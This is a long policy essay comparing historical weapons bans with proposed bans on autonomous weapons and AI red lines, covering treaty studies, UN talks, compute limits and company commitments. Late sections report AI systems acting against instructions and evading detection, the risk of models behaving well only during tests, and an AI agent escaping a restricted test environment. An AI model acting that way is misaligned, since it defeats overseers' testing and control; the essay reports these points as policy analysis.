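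The type of reason given for a ban may be a better guide to how the ban weakens than to whether it lasts. Supporters of harm-based limits tend to reconsider them in public. The Asilomar scientists ended their pause at a conference, the academies published conditions for editing embryos, and Finland explained why it was leaving the mine treaty. A government can say that a danger is smaller or more worth accepting than it once believed. It is harder to argue that poisoning people has become less cruel, and states that break bans on things widely thought repugnant usually deny it, as Syria and the Soviet Union did.

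### Why the evidence is weak

There are too few cases to separate these explanations. Crootof's study covers nine weapons, but its eight traits can combine in 256 ways, even if each is only recorded as present or absent. With so many possible factors, at least one will usually fit so few cases. Crootof admits that every successful ban results partly from its own circumstances, and does not try to say how much each trait matters.

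Uselessness and moral condemnation also tend to go together. Governments can easily condemn a weapon they don't want. A less useful weapon is also easier to condemn under the legal test, which counts suffering as unnecessary only when it exceeds what the military purpose requires. Stigma can in turn make a weapon less useful, because an army that expects never to use gas will not train with it or improve it. If all of this happens at once, readers cannot tell from the table whether armies rejected a weapon because it was useless or neglected it because it was shameful.

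The moral objection to a weapon sometimes grows stronger after the ban. According to Crootof, military manuals now tend to say that biological weapons are forbidden because they are indiscriminate, without mentioning the treaty. A ban can lead people to see a weapon as wrong, and later observers may mistake that belief for the reason the weapon was banned.

A ban that nobody has wanted to break looks like a success. Crootof calls the blinding laser ban possibly the most successful ever because it has no recorded violations, but it is also one of the least demanding bans and one of the hardest to check. A different measure of success, such as how many stockpiles states destroyed or how many major powers joined, would change the ranking. So would a different date, since the ban on gas looked like a failure in 1916 and much more like a success by 1945.

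In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas suggests a bias in the other direction. People probably underestimate how often restraint works, because they remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed but forget the projects that never got past planning. Maas notes that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The American physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Records of other abandoned projects may be secret or lost.

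Such cases show that states can hold back from powerful technologies more often than a list of treaties suggests. They are weaker evidence about bans, because many of the projects ended for unrelated reasons. Restraint does not require a real ban. Maas writes that people in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

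A larger study avoids relying on a handful of famous cases by looking at many kinds of treaties. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published it in 2022 as *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

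Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. It suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that the consequences of breaking them will be minor.

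Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This counts against a simple version of the verification theory and fits the case of Syria, where exposure did not lead to punishment. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, possibly because trading partners can retaliate on their own by raising tariffs, much as armies in the Second World War could answer gas with gas.

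The protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* set out comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of countries involved before the researchers had results, which makes it less likely that they picked out whichever patterns looked striking. But the study covers only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, and they are the ones that somebody chose to evaluate with statistics. A finding of no measurable effect can also mean that the data were too poor to detect one. The study did not compare absolute bans with other rules, or intrinsic reasons with harm-based ones.

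Weapons bans may do better than the average treaty. Crootof cites a 2007 study by James Morrow in which states complied with the bans on chemical and biological weapons more often than with other treaties on the conduct of war. But Morrow measured compliance, which is an easier standard to meet than the meta-analysis's test of whether treaties changed anything.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiations, with their publicity and pressure, may change behaviour more than the law does. Alternatively, governments may sign once they have already decided to change. The American blinding laser is compatible with both explanations, because the Pentagon cancelled it during the talks in Vienna, 13 years before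 the United States joined the protocol.

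## Do past weapons bans support a ban on autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon, once launched or switched on, selects and attacks targets without any further human decision. Most armed drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a remote operator chooses what to hit. There is no agreed legal definition, but *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (Rosert and Sauer, 2019) notes that the United States and the Red Cross both use one like this. A few weapons that fit it already exist. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar.

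An officer who launches a Harpy chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar it attacks. Campaigners usually want to ban weapons that operate without "meaningful human control", and people disagree about whether the officer's choice is specific enough to count as such control.

### Danger to civilians, danger of war, and dignity

Campaigners most often argue that autonomous weapons would kill civilians unlawfully. The law of war requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. It also forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage, a rule called proportionality. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to delegates at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), argues that machines would struggle with both rules, because fighters often blend in with the population and proportionality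 requires human judgement. A machine would also feel no compassion, so a dictator could use it against civilians without fearing a mutiny.

A second harm-based argument is that autonomous weapons would make wars more likely or harder to stop. Two armies' machines could react to each other before any commander understood what was happening, and leaders might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. The weapons could also be cheap. In a July 2015 open letter, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

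The intrinsic argument is that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, however accurate the machine is. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) traces one version to Immanuel Kant's principle that no human being may be treated as a mere object. It quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who wrote that giving a machine this power is "to abandon the concept of human dignity". Their objection, like the rule against unnecessary suffering, protects soldiers as well as civilians. An enemy may lawfully shoot a soldier but, on this view, may not let software make that decision.

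### Which case should campaigners lead with?

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions succeeded by stressing that these weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the campaign against autonomous weapons adopted the same message. Rosert and Sauer think this was a mistake. They share the worry about civilians but point out that better technology could remove it, as opponents of a ban already argue. The message also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe. A government could accept that message and agree only to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, for instance by using them on the high seas. Rosert and Sauer would therefore put human dignity first and insist that only humans may make life-and-death decisions.

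Their advice relies on the removal test. Suppose that soldiers kill 10 civilians in every 100 attacks and that a machine would kill 4. If an army replaced its soldiers with machines and carried out the same attacks, it would spare 6 civilians per 100. Someone who cared only about civilians might then want to require the machine, not ban it. But the army might attack more often if attacking became cheaper and safer. With N attacks in place of the original 100, it would kill more civilians than before if

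0.04N > 10

which means if it carried out more than 250. The average could also hide a rare disaster. Soldiers mostly make separate mistakes, whereas one software fault could affect every machine of the same model on the same day.

So even if autonomous weapons became accurate enough to obey the law, some harm-based objections would remain, because the weapons could still start an unintended war or make war too easy to choose. In 2019, Rosert and Sauer thought such accuracy was unlikely. AI has improved a great deal since then, so campaigners have more reason to plan for it, although recognising that a wounded man is trying to surrender is much harder than recognising a car.

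The dignity argument survives the test but has other difficulties. One objection is that people are equally dead whether a human or a machine kills them. Rosert and Sauer answer that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary and reduces the victim to a data point. But artillery crews often shell a position without knowing who is there, and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also decided to use force. Requiring a human decision about each victim seems to forbid much of ordinary warfare, while requiring only a general decision to use force may permit many autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer also warn that a society that no longer bears the moral burden of killing may lose touch with humanitarian norms. This is a prediction about effects, so evidence could count against it.

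Critics also object that "dignity" has several meanings and no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer reply that "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and armies still work with them. This is a fair reply, but the UN talks on cloning broke down when delegates who all valued dignity had to decide what it covered, and talks on autonomous weapons could fail in a similar way. Dignity gives a clear reason to ban machines that target people, but a weaker reason to ban a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. It is unclear whether it supports banning a machine that attacks tanks with crews inside.

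Rosert and Sauer expect the dignity message to appeal to the public, whose reaction they describe as mostly visceral. They cite polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. These figures do not show whether people would oppose a machine that killed fewer civilians. When researchers asked Americans about using nuclear weapons and showed them the death tolls side by side, about half accepted a strike that many would probably have rejected in the abstract.

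### The blinding laser ban as a model

Human Rights Watch had helped win the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, and twenty years later it proposed that ban as a model for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons. Its memorandum, written with a Harvard Law School clinic, draws five parallels:

- Both weapons offend public conscience, to which the Martens clause in the treaties on war appeals.
- Both threaten civilians.
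- Both could spread to terrorists and repressive governments.
- Governments disagreed about whether existing law already covered them, and a specific rule would settle the matter.
- Some governments feared that a ban would hold back useful technology.

On the last point, the memorandum notes that armies went on using lasers to guide weapons after 1995, and that surgeons now use them to correct eyesight. Similarly, a ban on autonomous weapons would still allow self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones. It would stop only research that was intended for autonomous weapons or could serve no other purpose.

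Powerful states may support banning a weapon out of self-interest if they expect it to spread. Experts at a Red Cross meeting in 1991 predicted that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. Cheap autonomous drones could give powerful states a similar reason to agree to a ban, provided they thought their rivals would obey it.

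The same month, Crootof replied that the laser ban was a poor precedent. She and Sean Watts had associated twelve traits with successful bans, and she found that only one, an active public campaign, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The others were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable. Autonomous weapons can work where a person would die or react too slowly, so armies have no full substitute for them. Armies can also use them without attacking indiscriminately. The weapons need not cause especially cruel injuries, because autonomy is mainly a way of delivering ordinary munitions. States that gave up blinding lasers knew exactly what they were losing, but nobody had agreed how to distinguish "fully" autonomous weapons from those that armies already had. Crootof compared autonomous weapons to crossbows and submarines, which states kept using despite attempts to restrict them.

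Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this reply. In its memorandum, it conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons might, and argued that the higher stakes make a ban "even more pressing". Crootof answered that Human Rights Watch had not considered how this difference would affect states' willingness to give up the weapons.

Crootof is right about what the precedent can show. The stakes affect how much good a ban would do, but the laser case was meant to show that states would accept one. Armies are least willing to do without weapons that might decide wars. High stakes can still lead states to agree if the weapon also endangers its owners, for example through accidental escalation. But states that feared nuclear war mostly agreed to limit their nuclear weapons rather than give them up. Crootof cites this as a sign that states may regulate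 what they will not prohibit, and she supported new rules on autonomous weapons.

### What still holds now that armies use them

Human Rights Watch's claim that the weapons "do not exist yet" was already doubtful in 2015 because of systems like the Harpy, and it is now out of date. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports growing alarm about the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A general ban would therefore no longer be preemptive, though a narrower one might still come before widespread use. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) cites activists who say that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have appeared in some conflicts but that armies have not adopted them widely.

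Crootof's point about usefulness has probably grown stronger. Armies that gave up blinding lasers could still dazzle the enemy or shoot. Without autonomy, an army can still pilot its drones remotely, but only while the radio link works, and jamming the link is an obvious defence. The more often enemies jam it, the more an army gains from drones that can finish an attack alone. In earlier cases, the bans that tended to fail were those on something that was useful or became useful.

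She is right that violations would be hard to detect. Two drones can look identical when only one has software that lets it attack without human permission, so an inspector might learn little from examining them. But this matters less than it may seem, because whether a ban includes inspections has been a poor guide to whether it lasts. The laser ban didn't need them because few armies were tempted to cheat. Armies would be more tempted to cheat on a ban on autonomous weapons, and suspecting a rival of cheating could be enough to make a government leave the treaty.

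Campaigners could partly overcome the lack of a clear line. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), which draws a comparison with the campaigns on lasers and landmines, recommends that they stop calling for a "ban" and instead call for a requirement of human control over weapons. Governments would then have to agree on how much control is enough, rather than on which machines count as fully autonomous. An operator who has three seconds to approve each target, for example, is formally in control but may accept whatever the machine proposes. Such a requirement would also be closer to a safety standard than to an absolute ban, unless it set a minimum that no army could waive.

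Human Rights Watch's parallels are stronger as reasons for wanting a ban than as evidence that states would accept one. Public discomfort helped change American policy on lasers in 1995, but the Pentagon also said it had no military requirement for them, which it has not said about autonomous weapons. The laser case therefore gives little support to a ban on autonomy in weapons generally, though it gives some to a narrow ban, for example on machines that hunt individual people, if armies come to think they can do without them.

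### From the 2023 appeal to the September draft

Human Rights Watch hoped in 2015 that states would start negotiating a treaty within about a year and finish it one or two years later. States set up a group of government experts in 2016 but never gave it a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross jointly asked states to conclude a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" by 2026. The wording implies an absolute ban on some autonomous weapons and conditions on the use of others. The two leaders called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that we must not cross", according to *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*. That December, 152 countries, including the United States, voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which requested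 a report on governments' views. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained.

The expert group finished its latest text in September 2026. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons"), Tan (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards on the last day. The deleted passages would have required the weapons to work predictably and reliably, armies to take ethics into account, and a human to review AI-chosen targets before a strike. The changes came in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off. The United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

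These deletions are a problem for Rosert and Sauer's strategy. Reliability is a safeguard against harm, while the passage on ethics allowed for arguments about dignity. The two governments rejected both, so a campaign that emphasised dignity might have met the same resistance. The text was not legally binding, and some of the deleted safeguards resembled the Pentagon's own 2023 rules. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise those rules within 90 days, but it had not published a new version by late September.

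### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed hardest for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

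*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might or might not be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. An hour and a half later, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included prohibitions.

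The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. States have therefore missed Guterres's target, and he leaves office at the end of December. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty immediately.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia says existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that any rules must take account of states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules. China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little.

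In 1995 the United States was the only country to oppose any protocol on lasers, and it changed its position within months. A similar reversal is less likely now, because the objectors include several military powers that are developing autonomous weapons themselves. Some observers and former military officers want willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer suggested in 2020 that campaigners should stay in the CCW and challenge its consensus rule, but dropping that rule would probably require consensus too.

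A separate treaty could attract many of the 98 states, but probably not the main producers. The landmine treaty shows that an agreement without the main producers can still achieve a good deal, but is fragile when Russia stays out. The five states that left the landmine treaty would have the same reason to keep autonomous weapons.

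## Do past bans support red lines for advanced AI?

Campaigners want governments to set AI red lines, which are absolute bans on a use, behaviour or capability of AI systems. Besides autonomous weapons, the proposed bans would cover mass surveillance, AI that copies itself and AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, two civil society groups and more than 300 prominent signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

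Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. Both groups of campaigners cite older agreements to show that governments can do what they ask.

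### What the cited treaties show

The Call's organisers cite eight agreements. One of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, supports their claim that rivals can agree on a ban, since the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it during the Cold War. But the United States had already given up its germ weapons, the Soviet Union cheated, and the treaty has no inspectors. The organisers want a treaty with robust verification and an independent oversight body. The Convention therefore shows that rivals can agree to a weaker treaty than the one the organisers want, and Iklé warned senators in 1974 not to treat even the Convention as a precedent for weapons that armies found more useful.

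The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it has inspectors. The organisers point out that the inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria's chemical attacks show the limits of checking only what a government declares.

The organisers correctly cite the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons as evidence that smaller countries can make binding law without the great powers. But five states have left the landmine treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear weapons treaty. A similar coalition on AI could set rules for products sold in its own markets, but it could not stop a company from training a dangerous model in the United States or China, where most leading developers are.

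Three of the other agreements are not absolute bans on a technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but it allowed exemptions for essential uses, and industry could develop substitutes. The High Seas Treaty regulates conservation in international waters. All three are evidence that governments can cooperate, but they provide little evidence of whether governments would forbid something valuable that has no substitute.

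The UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which the organisers credit with establishing "a crucial global norm", is the weakest precedent. It is a contested, non-binding text that diplomats settled for when they could not agree on a treaty. The norm against reproductive cloning is widespread, but UNESCO had already condemned the practice in 1997.

The MIRI researchers cite the blinding laser protocol as a precedent for prohibiting a new technology. The protocol was preemptive, but it bans only using and transferring the weapons. The researchers want to stop the development of superintelligence, because they fear that people could lose control of it before anyone decided to use it. The proposed ban on mirror life is a closer parallel, since its supporters also fear that the first success could be irreversible, but it has not become binding law.

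The MIRI researchers admit that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", but they consider superintelligence an exception because they think it is uniquely dangerous. If they are right, the case for a ban depends mainly on evidence about AI, and older treaties can only help show how to write and enforce one.

### Which evidence would weaken each line?

The Call's organisers divide their examples into uses (what people may do with AI) and behaviours (what AI systems can do). People tend to give intrinsic reasons for banning uses and harm-based reasons for banning behaviours. The predictions in the last column below are based on how earlier bans weakened.

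| Red line | Status in December 2026 | Main reason | What would probably weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned in the EU, with conditions | Intrinsic | Popular exceptions, narrower definitions |
| Hiding that a chatbot is an AI | Disclosure rules in the EU | Intrinsic | Users who prefer not to be reminded |
| AI control of nuclear launches | US–Chinese understanding of 2024 | Strategic and harm-based | Fear that a rival's AI would react faster |
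| AI help with weapons of mass destruction | Company safeguards | Harm-based | Evidence that AI adds little, or that safeguards work |
| Self-replication without authorisation | Proposed | Harm-based | Evidence that operators can stop every copy |
| Superintelligence | Proposed | Harm-based | Evidence of safety, or a rival close to building it |

The European Union's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Lawmakers gave an intrinsic reason in the preamble, writing that such practices contradict values like human dignity and equality.

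Many of the Act's bans have conditions, however. Manipulating people is illegal only if it causes significant harm or is likely to. Social scoring is illegal only if it leads to treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to the setting where the data came from. The rule on live face recognition in public is a licensing system, because police may use the technology, for example to look for a missing child, if a court or an independent authority approves.

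These lines will probably weaken through exceptions, because hardly anyone will openly defend social scoring. A government that wants to score its citizens can call the system fraud detection. The missing child is also the kind of sympathetic case that led some of Baron and Leshner's participants to give up an absolute answer.

A ban on AI systems that pretend to be human should last longer, since honest companies lose little by telling users the truth. People can object to being deceived even if the conversation was pleasant, so the main justification for the ban does not depend on harm. Fraudsters would still break the ban because they gain the most from deception.

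The proposed ban on helping people build weapons of mass destruction draws its moral authority from older bans. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September that countries could start with narrow agreements everyone can support, such as prohibiting the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons, whatever tools they use. A new agreement would therefore add the most if it made AI developers responsible for what their models can do.

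A ban on AI models that help people make weapons would need a threshold for how much help is too much, because even a chemistry textbook helps a little. If careful trials found that a model gave novices no more help than a search engine, there would be no case for restricting it. If safeguards reliably blocked dangerous requests, governments could replace the ban with a safety standard.

The objection to AI self-replication is that people might be unable to stop the copies, not that replication is wrong in itself. Scientists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA once they had studied how the altered bacteria behaved, and tests of AI systems could likewise lead to looser rules. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by scientists from several countries, puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through evaluations, quantitative guarantees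 or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross a line.

Testing is harder with AI than with bacteria. A clean record in 10,000 trials puts an upper bound on the risk only if the trials resemble real use. If an AI system could recognise a trial, which a bacterium cannot, it could behave well only while people were watching. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that some systems had already acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. A good test record might therefore persuade governments to lift a ban too early.

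Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. The 2015 committee on heritable genome editing set nearly the same two conditions. Within five years, leading academies were describing how a first edited pregnancy could go ahead. A ban on superintelligence could be weakened in the same way, and companies would push harder for that because they stand to earn far more from superintelligence than from genome editing.

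### How the draft agreement would draw its line

The MIRI researchers' proposed agreement would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Only the top level is an absolute ban, and the middle one is a licensing system. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so developers had passed the proposed limit before the researchers published it.

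Inspectors would look for the specialised chips that training requires. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the time this many chips would need to reach the upper limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

or about four years. They would reach the lower limit in about two weeks. The cap on chips would therefore do a lot to prevent secret training of the largest models and much less to prevent unapproved training of smaller ones.

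A ban on large training runs might be easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers, whereas a small laboratory can grow pathogens with ordinary equipment.

A limit on training compute would weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only about 10²⁴ after four years (3⁴ = 81), and a legal training run could produce it. The researchers would therefore also restrict research on training methods. Those restrictions would be much harder to verify, because a better method can be a few pages of mathematics. The researchers would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as technical checks.

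Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so any limit could be far too strict or too loose. Campaigners at the French Center for AI Safety, one of the two groups behind the Call, accept that people have misjudged the danger before. When OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019, it feared misuse and at first withheld the full model. The campaigners now think trying to ban models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake, though they think caution was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

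Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the draft agreement would have required approval for it but not made it illegal. Banning GPT-3 would have kept people from learning that the fear was exaggerated. The Asilomar scientists avoided this problem by keeping their pause short.

### Would rivals give up something this useful?

Supporters of red lines can reasonably argue that rival countries both fear a catastrophe. Neither the United States nor China would gain from an AI that nobody could control, just as neither side in the Cold War would have gained from an epidemic that reached its own cities. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. People with other worries might also support a halt. The MIRI researchers mention mass unemployment, misuse by criminals and a destabilised balance of power.

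But both governments also expect AI to make them richer and stronger, which is the weakest point in the comparison with older bans. Armies gave up blinding lasers, and most gave up germ weapons, because they had little need for them. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump telling the General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage AI and not "rein it in". Past bans suggest that a ban on something this valuable would fail unless governments came to believe that the forbidden version was useless or dangerous to whoever built it.

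Supporters of a halt believe that superintelligence would have no military value, because a country that built it first would lose control of it along with everyone else. If governments came to share this belief, the usefulness of AI would no longer be an obstacle to a ban, and a ban would serve every country's own interests. However, the evidence would have to convince generals and investors before anyone had built a superintelligence, when they could still see only the benefits of weaker systems.

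AI is also a general-purpose technology. A government can ban a germ weapon while allowing vaccines, but the same AI model may help one person repair software and another break into it. Banning only harmful uses leaves the capability available to criminals and foreign armies, while banning the capability itself also prevents the good uses.

A rough calculation shows how large the danger would have to be to justify that loss. Many experts, according to the MIRI researchers, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 820 million lives. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would immediately prevent all 62 million deaths that occur each year. A halt that removed the whole risk would then be worth a delay of up to

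820 ÷ 62 ≈ 13 years

If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of those deaths, the figure would be about 130 years. If the halt also removed only a tenth of the risk, the figure would return to 13 years. The calculation ignores future generations, and counting their loss would favour a longer halt. It also assumes that every country obeys. Still, it supports a long moratorium more clearly than a permanent ban, and the MIRI researchers would lift the halt once people could build superintelligence safely.

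### What companies did with their own limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept one set of limits in 2026 and dropped another. Early that year, the US Department of War wanted Anthropic to lift two restrictions from a $200 million contract, and the company refused, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The restrictions ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits.

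Amodei gave an intrinsic reason for restricting mass domestic surveillance, saying that it was incompatible with democratic values. He said that autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough for them. By the removal test, if its models improved, the company would probably keep the first restriction and reconsider the second.

In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make more powerful models safe enough. It argued that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors continued. This is a strategic reason, much like Finland's for leaving the mine treaty. The MIRI researchers agree that pausing alone would achieve little, estimating that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Keeping its limits in the military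 contract also hurt Anthropic's business. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also affected its dealings with defence contractors. But if it had paused for long, Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading companies accept "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

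OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The education technologist Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" (2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

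That criticism is too harsh, because a limit that moves only when safeguards improve could still stop a reckless company. But the proposal sets no number, so no company can break the limit. It is also a safety standard rather than a red line, because it would eventually let companies pass every threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested the perplexity measure and had earlier signed the Call, so at least one person supports both approaches.

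Anthropic announced a smaller step the same day. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

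The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Anthropic's waits would then add at most 84 days in total, and the proposed law would add 360 to 540. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei called the wait a "first small step" and an experiment, so he does not claim that it is enough.

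In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that developers can change the odds by how they train, test and restrain their models. He therefore prefers speed limits and wants rules about how to build AI. The MIRI researchers want nobody to build superintelligence yet, because they think no developer currently knows how to do it safely. Amodei and the MIRI researchers differ on prohibition because they disagree about these facts.

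Microsoft took a position between the two in December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends mandatory government testing and "graduated boundaries" for AI systems that do AI research on their own. The company also wants a discussion of whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits.

### The end-of-2026 target

The Call's organisers had a plan for reaching an agreement. Governments could endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and a UN meeting in July could define a fuller list. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would open talks on a binding treaty.

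By mid-2026 the organisers had held six workshops in five countries. The same six subjects came up each time, including loss of control, cyberattacks and the safety of children. The organisers saw this as a sign of possible agreement on what is unacceptable. But agreeing on subjects is easier than agreeing on what to prohibit, as the UN talks on cloning showed, and the organisers reported no list of prohibitions that governments had accepted.

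All 193 UN members were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines' as nations vie*, 2026). Later that month 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China did not join them.

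On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed that week on a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled further talks for November. The channel could help the two countries manage an accident, but it does not commit either to give anything up.

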